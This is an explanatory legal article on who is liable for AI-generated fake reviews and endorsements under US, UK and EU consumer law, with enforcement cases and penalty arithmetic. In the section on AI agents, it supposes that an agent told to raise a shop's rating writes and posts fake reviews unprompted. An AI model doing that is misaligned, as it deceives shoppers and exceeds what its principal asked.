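# Legal liability for AI-generated reviews, testimonials and endorsements

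## Reviews, testimonials and endorsements made with AI

Generative AI, software that produces text, images, speech or video on request, can write a customer review, invent a satisfied customer or make up statements by a real one. Sellers were already writing fake praise themselves or paying others to write it, and AI has mainly lowered the cost. When the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) banned fake reviews in its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), it noted that AI tools let bad actors quickly produce large numbers of realistic fakes and spread them across several platforms. Reviews are worth faking because, according to Truth in Advertising's *Endorsements and Testimonials*, most consumers trust what customers say about a business more than what the business says about itself, and nearly half treat a lack of reviews as a reason not to buy.

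Few people defend fake reviews, but there is disagreement about who should be held responsible for them, because several parties usually handle a fake review before a shopper reads it.

### What counts as a review, a testimonial or an endorsement

A *consumer review* is a customer's published evaluation of a product, service or business. Under the FTC's definition, it must appear on a site, or a part of a site, for collecting and displaying such evaluations. Ratings on a kettle's page in an online shop therefore count, but a comment about the kettle in a Reddit thread does not. A star rating counts even without text. The review platform Yelp objected that ratings without text tell other customers almost nothing, but the FTC replied that consumers may still rely on them.

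A *testimonial* is a customer's statement about a product that the seller uses in its own advertising. *Endorsement* is the widest term, covering any advertising message that people would take as the view of someone other than the seller, whether a customer, a celebrity or a professional body. The endorser does not have to exist, because the FTC's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) define an endorser as anyone or anything that appears to be an individual, group or institution. The FTC chose that wording to cover made-up organisations, the writers of fake reviews, and virtual influencers, which are computer-generated characters who promote products on social media.

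A review can become a testimonial when a business uses it in advertising, even if the wording stays the same. In one of the FTC's examples, a film critic's review is not an endorsement, but an excerpt from it in the producer's advertisement is. Similarly, FTC staff explain in their answers to businesses that a retailer displaying customers' reviews on its product pages is only hosting them. If the retailer features the best of them in its marketing, it is advertising and is responsible for their claims, even if it has no connection with the customers who wrote them.

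British law defines consumer reviews broadly. According to *Fake reviews* (2025), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) on the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, a consumer review is any review relevant to a buying decision. It can be a blog post, an opinion spoken in a video, a thumbs-up or part of a marketing letter, and its author need not be a consumer.

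### Why "AI-written" and "fake" are different things

A *fake review* misstates who the reviewer is, whether they used the product, or what happened when they did. The US rule lists three misrepresentations along these lines. Under the British Act, a review is fake if it purports to reflect a person's genuine experience but does not. Both definitions apply regardless of how the review was written. The reviewer does not have to be a paying customer. The CMA accepts a review of a gift, or of a hotel stay that the guest cut short because they felt unsafe.

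Reviews and endorsements can be fake without any use of AI. If a merchant pays one person to write fifty reviews of a kettle under fifty names, at least forty-nine of them are fake, even if that person typed every word and had used the kettle. A video that claims to show what one product can do while the presenter uses another is also fake.

AI-written fake reviews usually have no real customer behind them, but in a case from Singapore both the customers and the services were real. The Competition and Consumer Commission of Singapore reported in *Action Taken Against Lambency Detailing for AI-Generated Fake Reviews on Sgcarmart.com* that a company called Quantum Globe had submitted five-star reviews using its customers' information without their knowledge. ChatGPT had written the text to match the work the company had done for each customer, but the customers had not rated that work themselves.

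A hotel guest with little English might tell a chatbot that the room was clean and the street was loud, and ask for a paragraph. AI wrote all of the resulting text, but this AI-assisted review is honest as long as the software adds nothing. If the chatbot adds a helpful receptionist whom the guest never met, and the guest posts the paragraph without noticing, the review misstates the guest's experience. Probably nobody would be liable for it in the United States, since FTC staff state that ordinary consumers cannot be liable under the rule for what they write in reviews.

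Rewording by AI can also make a review more positive than its author's opinion. For example, a chatbot might call a stay delightful when the guest found it adequate. FTC staff read the US rule as covering what happened to the reviewer but not the reviewer's opinion, so it doesn't apply to someone who claims to like a product they dislike. The CMA's examples of fake reviews, however, include one stating that a product met expectations when it did not. A review inflated by a chatbot could therefore be banned in the UK without breaking the US rule.

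The remaining case is a video testimonial by an AI-generated person. FTC staff, asked about TikTok's ready-made AI presenters, Symphony Avatars, said the US rule does not ban them outright. How the rule applies depends on whom viewers take the avatar to be and whether its words reflect a real customer's experience. An avatar that lists a face cream's features without claiming to have used it is a spokesperson and gives no testimonial. An avatar that delivers a real customer's words stands in for that customer, much as an actor would. The testimonial is then genuine, but the advertisement can still mislead. The FTC gives the example of an acne treatment advertisement in which the stand-in's complexion differs from the real endorser's. If the avatar says the cream cleared "my" skin in two weeks and no customer ever reported that, the testimonial is fake.

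The FTC's proposed rule would have banned testimonials by someone who "does not exist", which could have covered virtual influencers who deceive nobody. The FTC therefore redrafted it, and the final rule bans misrepresenting that the person exists.

### The chain behind one fake review

If the kettle is mediocre and its ratings show it, the merchant decides whether to order fake reviews and gains the most from them, through sales and a higher place in the shop's rankings. The merchant is also in a position to notice suspicious reviews. The FTC mentions reviews that arrive too soon after purchase, come in a sudden mass or describe the wrong product. But a rival might be responsible instead. It could order fake reviews attacking the kettle or, as the FTC acknowledges, order fake praise for it and then report that praise to the platform.

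Our merchant goes to a review broker, a person or company that sells fake reviews. The broker earns a fee, chooses the method and knows the reviews are fake. The CMA describes brokers who run social-media groups to recruit people willing to post, and others who sell software-generated reviews that look as if individual customers wrote them. Some businesses sell search-engine optimisation that promises a better rating and use fake reviews as one way to achieve it, so a careless merchant may know much less than the broker does.

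The broker needs text, so it subscribes to a writing tool. The tool's maker decides what the software will produce and how to advertise it, and collects a subscription fee whether or not the kettle sells. It cannot tell from a request for a kettle review whether the user owns a kettle. How far this excuses the maker depends partly on the product. The excuse is weaker for a dedicated review generator than for a general chatbot that writes reviews among many other things, because, as Truth in Advertising's *The Growing AI Conundrum* argues, consumers have no economic reason to pay for help with their own honest reviews.

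A paid poster then puts the text online. This person controls an account that looks like a customer's, knows whether they have used the kettle, and receives a little money or the kettle itself. In one arrangement the CMA describes, posters buy the product with their own money and are refunded once they have submitted a positive review. Because the purchase is real, the platform may well mark the review as a *verified review*, meaning one linked to a confirmed purchase. Software can also post the text, leaving no human poster to identify.

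The platform decides which reviews to publish and remove. It doesn't see the product in use, but it can detect patterns that shoppers can't, such as reviewers who share an internet address, groups of accounts that review the same businesses, or a spike in five-star ratings. Some review sites also take sales data from the merchant's order system so that only confirmed buyers can write reviews. This helps against fake reviews from strangers, but much less against a dishonest merchant, who supplies the data. Platforms have mixed incentives to remove fakes, because a large stock of reviews attracts visitors but too many obvious fakes put them off. Deleting reviews freely isn't a solution, because the CMA warns that removing a genuine negative review may mislead consumers as much as publishing a fake positive one.

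The shopper comes last, controls only their own purchase, and may look only at the star rating. The shopper pays for a worse kettle than the one promised, and a competitor who bought no reviews loses a sale.

### The legal ideas

US law covers most of this conduct under its general bans on deceptive and unfair practices. Under the test as restated by the FTC (2016), a statement, omission or practice is *deceptive* if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it would probably affect what they do. The US advertisers' trade body notes that the FTC does not have to prove that anyone lost money (ANA, 2025). A testimonial can be deceptive even if it is true. For example, if a customer truthfully reports losing forty pounds on a diet product but most customers lose five, the testimonial can deceive readers because they usually assume that they can expect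 the specific result it describes.

A practice is *unfair* if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Unlike deception, unfairness depends on harm rather than on a message, so it can apply to companies that never addressed shoppers. The FTC used it against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, in a case it later set aside. *Using AI for Product Reviews and Testimonials*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, quotes the FTC's reasoning that shoppers could not avoid the harm because the generated reviews looked too authentic to tell from real ones.

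The regulator does not need most of this proof for a *banned practice*. Submitting or commissioning a fake review is automatically unfair under the British Act, so the CMA does not have to show that the review affected anyone's decision.

Laws also vary in what the wrongdoer must have known. Some impose liability for the act alone, while others require proof that the defendant knew of the falsehood or should have known. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, wanted the FTC's 2024 rule to have no knowledge requirement, arguing that the general ban on deception has none. The FTC kept "knew or should have known" for merchants who buy reviews or publish testimonials, because it thought it unreasonable to hold a company liable for a testimonial it had no reason to doubt. A legislature can also avoid the question of knowledge by imposing a duty. In the UK, a business that publishes reviews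 must take reasonable and proportionate steps to keep fakes out, and it can break the law by failing to take them, regardless of what it knew about any single review.

Some people help with fake reviews without writing, buying or publishing them, and the law needs a rule on assistance to hold them liable. The British ban extends to offering traders services that facilitate fake reviews, for instance by getting accounts past a site's detection. The American doctrine of *means and instrumentalities* makes a supplier liable for giving others the means to deceive consumers. How far US law goes in punishing helpers is contested. While the FTC was drafting its rule, the US Chamber of Commerce asked it to confirm that the statute contains no express authority for "assisting and facilitating" liability, and the FTC declined to address the point.

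The consequences of losing differ too. A *civil penalty* is money paid to the state as punishment, and *redress* is money returned to the consumers who lost it. Under the US rule, the FTC can obtain a penalty only if the offender knew that the conduct was unlawful, or if the circumstances made that plain. Once the FTC has proved a violation, redress does not depend on the offender's state of mind. The CMA can fine businesses directly, according to the UK government's *Online reviews and endorsements*. Regulators often accept an *undertaking* instead, a formal promise to stop or change the conduct, such as the one Quantum Globe gave in Singapore.

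### Four views of who should answer

Some would place liability on the business that uses a fake review or endorsement, because it chooses to do so and gets the resulting sales. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) describes the FTC moving in this direction. Others would hold the sellers of the tools or reviews liable, because a single supplier can serve any number of dishonest merchants. Others would hold the platform liable, because it has the evidence and can remove the reviews, and Consumer Reports (2024) complains that platforms that tolerate abuse face too few consequences. Still others propose labeling AI-made endorsements, or making them traceable, at the source, so that everyone who later encounters them can tell they were made with AI.

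These views differ on two questions of fact. The first is whether anyone can recognise an AI-written review. If platforms can, a duty to remove fakes looks reasonable. If they cannot, the duty will either achieve little or push them into deleting honest reviews, and marking the text at the source becomes more attractive. Even a perfect detector would solve only part of the problem, because it would flag the hotel guest's AI-written review and pass the fifty kettle reviews, which people wrote.

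The other is whether enforcement can keep pace with the volume. Pursuing merchants one at a time makes sense while fakes are slow and costly to produce. If a broker can replace a thousand deleted reviews overnight, regulators have a reason to pursue fewer, larger targets, in practice tool makers and platforms. One member of the public told the FTC in 2023 that its rule was pointless because fakes are hard to trace and the people who write them are hard to punish. The FTC replied that difficulty enforcing a rule against some violators is no reason to do without it.

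## How US law treats a business that uses fake reviews

The main reason to hold the merchant liable is that it orders the fake reviews and profits from them. The merchant is also easier to find than most of the people who helped it. A paid poster may be known only by a username, but a merchant has to take payments and ship goods, which leaves bank records and addresses.

A law aimed at merchants can also be enforced without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote a review. Investigators need to find out whether the review came from a real customer, and the merchant's sales records will often show this. The law can cover fakes written by employees or generated by chatbots, and it does not penalise a hotel guest who used a chatbot to help write an honest review.

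The FTC's 2024 rule (16 CFR Part 465) mostly follows this reasoning. Some consumer groups and companies wanted it to include duties for review platforms. The FTC replied that such duties were beyond the scope of a rule about "those responsible for inarguably unfair or deceptive acts or practices".

### What the rule forbids

Section 465.2 matters most for AI. It covers reviews and testimonials that misrepresent, openly or by implication, whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience was. A chatbot can produce all three kinds. If our merchant has a chatbot write as "Karen, mother of three", the reviewer doesn't exist. If a paid poster uses their real name to submit the chatbot's paragraph about a kettle that never arrived, the reviewer exists but never used the product. If a genuine buyer's review claims that the kettle boils in forty seconds when it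 takes four minutes, it misstates their experience. The misrepresentation must also be material, so a wrong remark about the colour of the box would probably not count.

No provision of the FTC's rule mentions AI, but the agency confirmed in a footnote that the rule covers AI-generated reviews and said it hoped to deter people from using AI to fake reviews. *FTC Clamps Down on False and Misleading Customer Reviews*, a summary by the law firm Revision Legal, lists AI-generated reviews among the fakes that the rule prohibits. That description is too broad if it includes honest reviews that AI helped to word.

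What the FTC has to prove depends on how the merchant came by the fake:

| What the merchant does | Section | What it must have known about the review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writes, creates or sells a fake review or testimonial | 465.2(a) | No knowledge requirement in the text |
| Buys a fake review of its own business or products, or spreads a fake testimonial about them | 465.2(b) | Knew or should have known that it was fake |
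| Procures a fake review for another company's site from its staff, its agents or their immediate relatives | 465.2(c) | Knew or should have known that it was fake |
| Pays for reviews on condition that they are positive, or that they are negative | 465.4 | No knowledge requirement in the text |

A merchant that asks a chatbot to write fifty reviews from happy customers is creating fake reviews and almost certainly knows it. A merchant that buys fake reviews from a broker might know less. If a marketing agency delivers twelve videos of satisfied customers who are all AI-generated, a merchant that publishes them is spreading fake testimonials, but the FTC still has to show that the merchant knew or should have known they were fake. That would be fairly easy if the agency could not supply a single customer's name or order number.

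AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, make it harder to tell whether a business created a fake review or bought it. A merchant might tell an agent to raise the shop's rating without mentioning reviews, and the agent might then write and post fake ones. The FTC could argue that the merchant created the reviews through its own software, in which case the merchant's ignorance would be no defence. The merchant could reply that it bought a service and had no reason to expect fakes. The rule's wording does not clearly settle this.

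Trade groups objected to the "should have known" standard. A retailers' association wanted merchants to be liable for spreading a testimonial only if they actually knew it was false. The FTC declined and gave "disseminate" its everyday meaning, to spread something. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, which represents over 700 media, brand and technology companies, argued at a hearing that complying with the standard would be expensive. Its evidence was two member surveys with eighteen and nineteen replies, only a few of which included cost estimates. The presiding judge found that this evidence could not show whether the costs would be minimal. The FTC went ahead, relying on its own estimate that honest businesses would pay relatively little.

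Other parts of the rule deal with conduct that often accompanies fake reviews. Insiders may not review the business without disclosing their connection to it. A business may not run a review site that passes as independent, or use groundless legal threats to get a bad review taken down. It may not claim that its site shows all or most of the reviews submitted if it holds back negative ones. In one investigation, the FTC learned of more than 4,500 merchants that automatically published only four- and five-star reviews. The section on paid reviews also covers paying for bad reviews of a rival.

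The FTC's rule on fake reviews also bans buying fake signs of social media influence, such as followers and views. This could matter for AI because a chatbot's praise under a company's own Facebook post may not be a consumer review. The rule's definition covers only reviews posted in a place set aside for them. The FTC would then have to treat the praise as a testimonial, a fake sign of influence, or ordinary deception.

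In its draft rule, the FTC proposed to ban moving reviews from one product to a substantially different one, such as showing a toaster's reviews under a kettle. It dropped that section in January 2024, which leaves the practice mainly to the general ban on deception.

### Why the FTC wanted a rule

Fake reviews were already illegal under the general ban on deceptive practices, but the FTC had trouble getting money from the people who used them. For years it had asked federal courts to order refunds under section 13(b) of the FTC Act. In AMG Capital Management v. FTC (2021), the Supreme Court held that the section does not allow courts to order refunds or other equitable monetary relief.

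That left section 19 of the Act as the main route to refunds, and it is slow when the merchant has broken only the general ban. The FTC must first win an administrative case and obtain an order to stop, which may not become final until the appeals are over. It must then start a separate case in federal court and prove that the conduct was fraudulent or dishonest. If the merchant has broken a specific rule, the FTC can seek refunds in federal court at once. The FTC expected this quicker route to free staff for other work.

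An FTC rule against fake reviews lets the agency seek civil penalties. The FTC argued that without an efficient way to do so, people who deceive with reviews have little fear of punishment.

Refunds depend on what a business knew or should have known about the reviews, while penalties also depend on what it knew about the law. If a merchant pays a "reputation management" firm and fifty glowing reviews appear overnight, some of them for a product it doesn't sell, it should have known that the reviews were fake. It has broken the rule and owes refunds for the harm, even if it had never heard of the rule. A small trader may be able to avoid a penalty by pleading ignorance of the law, but a national retailer with a legal department could not.

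### The Endorsement Guides, the states and private suits

The Consumer Review Rule covers only part of what US law forbids. The FTC's Endorsement Guides explain how the general ban on deception applies to endorsements. Keller and Heckman's *FTC Warns 10 Companies to Comply with the Consumer Review Rule* (2025) describes the Guides as guidance. A merchant that ignores them doesn't automatically owe anything, because the FTC still has to prove deception under the FTC Act, and any refunds then take longer to obtain.

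The Guides cover some uses of AI that the rule probably doesn't. As Revision Legal summarises them, an advertiser may not reword an endorsement so that it distorts the endorser's opinion. Suppose our merchant asks a chatbot to shorten a customer's testimonial, and it changes "adequate for the price" to "brilliant value". This might not breach the rule, because the customer is real, owns the kettle and had the experience described, and FTC staff read the rule as covering experiences and not opinions. But it distorts the customer's opinion, which the Guides don't allow. The Guides also cover results that are real but unusual. An advertiser has to disclose what buyers can generally expect, and adding "results not typical" is not enough.

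State attorneys general enforce their states' own consumer-protection laws. According to Hinch Newman's *5 Star Analysis FTC Investigating Fake Google + Yelp Reviews*, they are aggressively investigating fake reviews on Google and Yelp, including AI-generated ones, and seeking heavy penalties. The article is a law firm's marketing and names no cases, but the FTC did rely on state and private cases as evidence that fake reviews were common.

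Shoppers cannot sue under the FTC's rule, because the FTC Act leaves enforcement to the government. They can often sue under state law, and a competitor can sue for false advertising under the federal Lanham Act. Neither remedy is easy to use. A shopper who bought a bad kettle has lost perhaps thirty dollars, and a competitor has to show that it lost sales because of the fake reviews and not the price.

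### Enforcement since December 2025

The rule took effect on 21 October 2024. The FTC took its first public step to enforce it on 22 December 2025, when it sent warning letters to ten companies. Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* notes that the FTC did not name them. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Sends Warning Letters to Companies*, each recipient had five business days to respond and faced possible penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

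The letters were not findings of liability, and because the recipients are unnamed, outsiders can't check whether any of them changed its practices. But the letters included a summary of the conduct the rule prohibits, and a company that has read it will struggle to claim later that it did not know the law. DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025) reports that the FTC set aside its order against Rytr on the same day.

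In April 2026 the FTC brought a case against TruHeight, a Nevada company that advertised its gummies, capsules and protein shakes as making children and teenagers taller and sold them for up to $120 a bundle. According to the FTC, TruHeight's only clinical evidence was a company-sponsored study of 32 people, which found no meaningful difference between those who took the product and those who did not. In *Concurring Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026), Ferguson and fellow commissioner Mark Meador mention reviews in which customers or their parents claimed growth of as much as six inches in a year.

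The FTC alleged that TruHeight's employees wrote several thousand five-star reviews on its website that appeared to come from customers. It also alleged that the company gave customers free or discounted products for five-star reviews on its own site and others, and that it used fake social media profiles run by bots to post software-generated comments on its Facebook and Instagram pages. The FTC did not say whether generative AI or simpler software produced the comments, and its charges did not depend on which was used.

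According to the FTC, TruHeight paid a vendor to create the bot profiles on its pages. The FTC charged the company and its two owners and joint chief executives, Eden Stelmach and Justin Rapoport, but not the vendor, and it has not mentioned action against the vendor in any of its announcements about the case. Pursuing only the buyer has a real drawback, because a supplier of fake profiles can presumably serve other merchants too.

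The settlement carried a judgment of $4 million. According to the FTC's *TruHeight; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2026), TruHeight and its owners must pay $750,000 in three instalments, and the FTC suspends the rest because they cannot afford it. They may not misrepresent reviewers or buy reviews on the condition that they express a particular sentiment. The order generally lasts twenty years, and the FTC has since made it final by a vote of 2–0.

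The Department of Justice and the Illinois attorney general sued Premium Home Service on 11 May 2026, after a notification from the FTC. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* describes a business that posed as a home repair company, employed no technicians, and created online listings with local telephone numbers and addresses near customers' homes. Mondaq's *FTC and State AGs Target Reviews and Deceptive Business Listings* adds that the complaint accuses the company of fabricating reviews to influence its ratings, and that more than 100,000 consumers paid it tens of millions of dollars. Unlike the TruHeight order, the complaint asks for civil penalties, so the case could show how a court counts fake reviews.

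Fake or deceptive reviews also featured in two FTC cases in October 2026. In one, a federal court temporarily halted Digital Forensics, which sold help to victims of sexual blackmail (FTC, 2026). According to Newsroom America, the allegations include deceptive reviews. In the other, the FTC (2026) sued the operators of GovAssist.com and Entry.com, websites that offered help with passports. The FTC accuses them of posing as the government in search advertisements, collecting over $40 million from more than 300,000 people, and inflating their reputation with fake praise on Trustpilot and other platforms (Diaz, 2026). The suit relies on the FTC Act, a rule against impersonating the government and a financial privacy law, but not on the reviews rule, although the scheme allegedly continued long after that rule took effect.

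In all of these cases the fake reviews supported a larger deception, such as a supplement with no good evidence behind it or a repair firm that employed no repairers. It makes sense for a small agency like the FTC to start there, where the harm is greatest. These cases are a weaker guide to how it would treat our kettle seller, whose product is real but mediocre, and who might reasonably conclude that the FTC has more urgent targets.

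### What 500 fake reviews could cost

The maximum penalty was $51,744 per violation when the FTC issued the rule, and it had risen to $53,088 by the time of the warning letters. Venable's *FTC Signals Heightened Enforcement of New Consumer Review Rule* (2025) predicted another inflation increase in 2026, but when the FTC announced the TruHeight case in April, it still gave $53,088 as the maximum for violating one of its orders.

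If our merchant buys 500 fake reviews and a court treats each one as a violation, the most it can owe is

500 × $53,088 = $26,544,000.

A merchant that bought 500 fake reviews is very unlikely to pay the maximum penalty of about $26.5 million, which counts each review as a separate violation. A court has to consider how culpable the merchant was, whether it has done this before, what it can afford and whether the penalty would put it out of business. The FTC acknowledges that courts may set much lower amounts per violation and will decide how to count the violations. If a court treated the whole purchase as one violation, the maximum would fall to $53,088, or about $106 a review.

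TruHeight is paying $750,000, the maximum penalty for about fourteen reviews, but employees wrote several thousand of the reviews on its website. If they wrote 3,000, the maximum penalty would be about $159 million, and the company is paying about $250 per review.

The comparison is rough, because TruHeight's payment is redress, not a penalty, and it also settles the claims about height. The timing would also have made a large penalty harder to obtain, since the FTC says the employees' reviews were on the site until at least November 2024, only weeks after the rule took effect. But the main limit was how much TruHeight could pay. Ferguson and Meador described the settlement as all the redress the company and its owners could pay, and even the $4 million judgment was more than five times that amount.

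A merchant deciding whether to buy reviews should therefore pay little attention to the $26.5 million. Its real risk is losing most of what it has and having to report to the FTC for years. That may well be enough to frighten an established business, but someone who set up a company last month to sell one product has little to lose.

### Merchants who are insolvent, abroad or anonymous

Insolvency is the clearest weakness in the merchant-liability view. The TruHeight case went about as well as the FTC could expect and still left $3.25 million unpaid. Charging the owners personally stops them from escaping liability by closing the company, but the FTC can't collect money they no longer have. Bans on future conduct still apply to a merchant without money, and each breach of a final order can bring its own penalty, so a second offence is riskier than the first.

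An order restricts only the conduct it covers, and helps only if the person obeys it. Scott Zuckerman, the owner of the passport websites, has been under an FTC order since December 2021 over his unrelated phone surveillance app, SpyFone. The alleged passport scheme began by October 2023. This is weak evidence that orders fail, because the earlier order dealt with surveillance, not reviews, and the new allegations are unproven. It does suggest that someone removed from one trade may be free to try another.

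The FTC's reach can extend to merchants based abroad. In November 2026 the clothing retailer Shein, which began in China and is now based in Singapore, agreed to pay $100 million to settle FTC allegations about shipping times, the origin of its cotton and its customer reviews. *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that the money will go to consumers and that the order will prohibit Shein from suppressing negative reviews. Shein admitted no liability and said it still disagreed with parts of the FTC's account. The settlement was still a proposal in early December, according to *Shopped at Shein?* (Hooke, 2026).

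Shein had good reasons to settle, because it sells to millions of Americans and had listed its shares in Hong Kong two months earlier. A foreign workshop that sells kettles through an online marketplace under a new brand name has no such business or listing to protect. The FTC could sue the workshop and might win by default, but it could collect the money only if the workshop had assets in the United States or a foreign court helped. None of the FTC cases described here involved a seller like that.

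An anonymous merchant is easier to identify if it takes money from its victims, because the payments have to end up in somebody's account and a government agency can demand the records. Premium Home Service allegedly hid behind invented local addresses, and investigators still identified the company and its owner. Payments are much harder to trace when the merchant sells only briefly, through a marketplace account in a false name, and withdraws the proceeds before anyone complains. Payment records don't help identify a rival who posts fake one-star reviews of our kettle, because the rival never takes a payment from the people who read them.

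## How other countries treat a business that uses fake reviews

A business that the FTC cannot reach still has to obey the laws of its own country and of every other country it sells to. Most of these laws, like US law, hold a business responsible for the fake reviews it writes or buys. They differ more in what a regulator has to prove and how much it can make the business pay.

### The British ban

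Since 6 April 2025, paragraph 13 of Schedule 20 to the UK's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* has banned submitting a fake review or commissioning someone else to write or submit one.

The paragraph does not mention AI, but it defines "writing" to include creating by any means. So a merchant that pays an agency for chatbot-written reviews has commissioned someone to write them. The CMA lists buying software-generated reviews among its examples of a breach.

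A merchant that generates fake reviews with a chatbot has not commissioned another person, because a chatbot is not a person. The Act defines submitting a review as supplying it with a view to publication, so the merchant does not break the ban until it sends one off.

British law is stricter than the US rule on merchants that buy fake reviews, because paragraph 13 doesn't require that the merchant "knew or should have known" they were fake. For the marketing agency's twelve videos of AI-generated customers, the FTC would have to show that the merchant had reason to suspect them, but the CMA would only have to show that the reviews were fake and that the merchant had commissioned them. A merchant that paid for "a better rating" might argue that it had commissioned marketing, not reviews, and the Act doesn't clearly settle that question. But if the merchant put the videos on its own website,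 it would also be publishing them, and would have to take reasonable steps to keep fakes out. The CMA expects this even of a small trader that publishes only its own customers' reviews.

The British ban also makes AI agents a little easier to deal with, because it matters much less whether a merchant created or bought the fakes that its agent posted. Cochrane (2026), the CMA's executive director for consumer protection, wrote in *Direct consumer enforcement* that businesses using AI remain accountable to consumers and that new technology does not change their duties. That is a regulator's opinion, and a merchant could still argue in court that it never "submitted" what its agent posted.

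Paragraph 13 also bans reviews that hide an incentive. A merchant may give customers free kettles in return for reviews if it makes this clear to readers and the reviews reflect real experience. The CMA counts discounts, vouchers, free stays and event invitations as incentives, but probably not entry into a prize draw. It doesn't accept a disclosure that readers can see only by clicking "learn more". A merchant also breaks the ban by offering an unhappy customer a refund to delete criticism from a review, if the edited version no longer reflects what happened.

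A merchant does not commit a crime merely by breaking the ban. The Act makes most of the 32 listed practices criminal offences, but not those involving reviews, disguised advertising in the media or direct appeals to children. The CMA notes that the same conduct may also breach the Fraud Act 2006.

### How the CMA fines a merchant

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can decide that a business has broken consumer law and fine it, while the FTC needs a court to impose a civil penalty. Under the CMA's guidance (CMA, 2025), it opens a case, usually names the business publicly, and collects evidence. If it believes the business broke the law, it issues a provisional notice with the evidence and the proposed penalty, and the business can respond in writing or at a hearing. The CMA then issues a final notice, which the business has 60 days to appeal in court.

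The maximum fine in the UK is 10% of global turnover or £300,000, whichever is greater, so the fixed sum applies to any business with a turnover below £3 million. If our kettle seller takes £400,000 a year, 10% would be only £40,000, but the CMA could fine it up to £300,000, or nine months' sales. The maximum doesn't depend on the number of fake reviews, whereas in the United States 500 fake reviews could in theory cost a business ten times as much as 50. The CMA does consider the seriousness of the breach when it sets the amount.

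The CMA can also order a business to compensate consumers. If the business ignores the order without a reasonable excuse, the CMA can fine it up to 5% of turnover or £150,000, whichever is greater, and add a penalty for each day of delay.

Most businesses will probably try to avoid a final decision against them. A business that settles early can cut its fine by up to 40%, but it must admit that it broke the law and give up its right to appeal. If the CMA accepts an undertaking instead, the business pays no penalty and admits nothing. The CMA is unlikely to accept an undertaking from a business that has broken an earlier one.

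### Dignity and Pasta Evangelists

In March 2026 the CMA opened five investigations into reviews, which it announced in *Fake and misleading reviews*. Three of them, into Autotrader, Feefo and Just Eat, concern how companies moderate reviews or calculate star ratings. The other two concern how merchants obtained reviews of their own services. The CMA is investigating whether Dignity, which operates 46 crematoria, asked its staff to write positive reviews of them. It is also investigating whether Pasta Evangelists offered customers discounts on future orders for five-star reviews on delivery apps, without this being clear to readers, according to its *Pasta Evangelists* (2026) case page.

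The CMA may not need to show that any of these reviews was false. Its guidance says that asking a member of staff for a review can count as commissioning it, so a Dignity employee's sincere praise for a relative's funeral at one of its crematoria could be unlawful if the review hid the writer's job. Similarly, a hidden discount would be enough to make a Pasta Evangelists review unlawful, even if the customer thought the food deserved five stars anyway.

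Dignity reported a turnover of £326.3 million for 2024 and Pasta Evangelists £33.2 million, so on those figures the maximum fines would be about £32.6 million and £3.3 million. Actual fines are likely to be much lower. Cochrane reported in October 2026 that the CMA had settled seven cases since April and imposed fines of just over £11.8 million. That is an average of about £1.7 million per case if all the fines came from those settlements. All seven cases appear to concern pricing, not reviews.

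The CMA had expected to give an update on the review cases in September 2026, but on 14 October Cochrane wrote that all five were still in progress and that an update would follow "in the coming months". The CMA has no legal deadline. It had reached no finding against either company and, eighteen months after the ban took effect, had not announced a fine for fake reviews. Cochrane also reminded businesses that asking staff to write reviews could be unlawful, which is close to what the CMA suspects Dignity of doing.

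The two investigations are the first test of how the CMA uses its power to fine merchants. Neither involves an allegation of AI use, but the same paragraph of the law would apply to a merchant that used a chatbot to write fake reviews.

### Point 23c of the EU blacklist

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has its own list of practices that are always unfair. Point 23c, added by a 2019 amendment and applicable since May 2022, bans traders from promoting products by submitting false consumer reviews or endorsements, commissioning others to submit them, or misrepresenting genuine ones. Like the British ban, it doesn't depend on who or what wrote the review, and its text doesn't mention the trader's knowledge. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2015 that a company could commit a misleading practice by mistakenly giving a single customer wrong information.

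The EU ban is slightly narrower than the British one because it includes the words "in order to promote products". It clearly covers a merchant that orders praise for its own kettle. If the merchant orders one-star reviews of a rival's kettle, a regulator would have to argue that this promotes the merchant's own kettle. That argument seems reasonable, but the British text doesn't require it.

The directive applies to any trader that targets EU consumers, including traders based outside the EU. Each of the 27 member states has to write it into national law and enforce that law, because authorities cannot use the directive directly against a merchant. In Germany, for example, competitors and consumer associations do much of the enforcement by suing for injunctions. When authorities in several countries act together against a widespread infringement, national law must allow a maximum fine of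 at least 4% of the trader's turnover in those countries, or at least €2 million if the turnover is unknown. In other cases countries have more freedom, so the penalty for the same fake reviews depends partly on where the merchant sells.

Consumer groups say that national authorities often do nothing. According to Euroconsumers (2025), its Spanish member OCU analysed 6.5 million reviews on Amazon, TripAdvisor and Booking.com and found that up to 8.5%, or about 550,000, were fake. OCU gave its findings to the Spanish authority, which Euroconsumers says took no action. The figure is an upper estimate from an organisation that was lobbying for stronger enforcement. Even if it is right, it doesn't identify the merchants who ordered the reviews, and the authority would need to know that before fining anyone under point 23c. Poland's consumer authority has fined companies that sold fake reviews,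 but those cases are easier to build because sellers have to advertise.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would replace the directive and move its contents into a regulation. A regulation applies directly in every member state, without national versions. The proposal keeps the blacklist, including its ban on false reviews. The Commission's summary of the new rules covers subjects such as manipulative design, influencers, addictive features and pricing, but not reviews. In *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), the consumer federation BEUC had asked the EU to prohibit incentivised reviews, which the UK allows if the incentive is clear.

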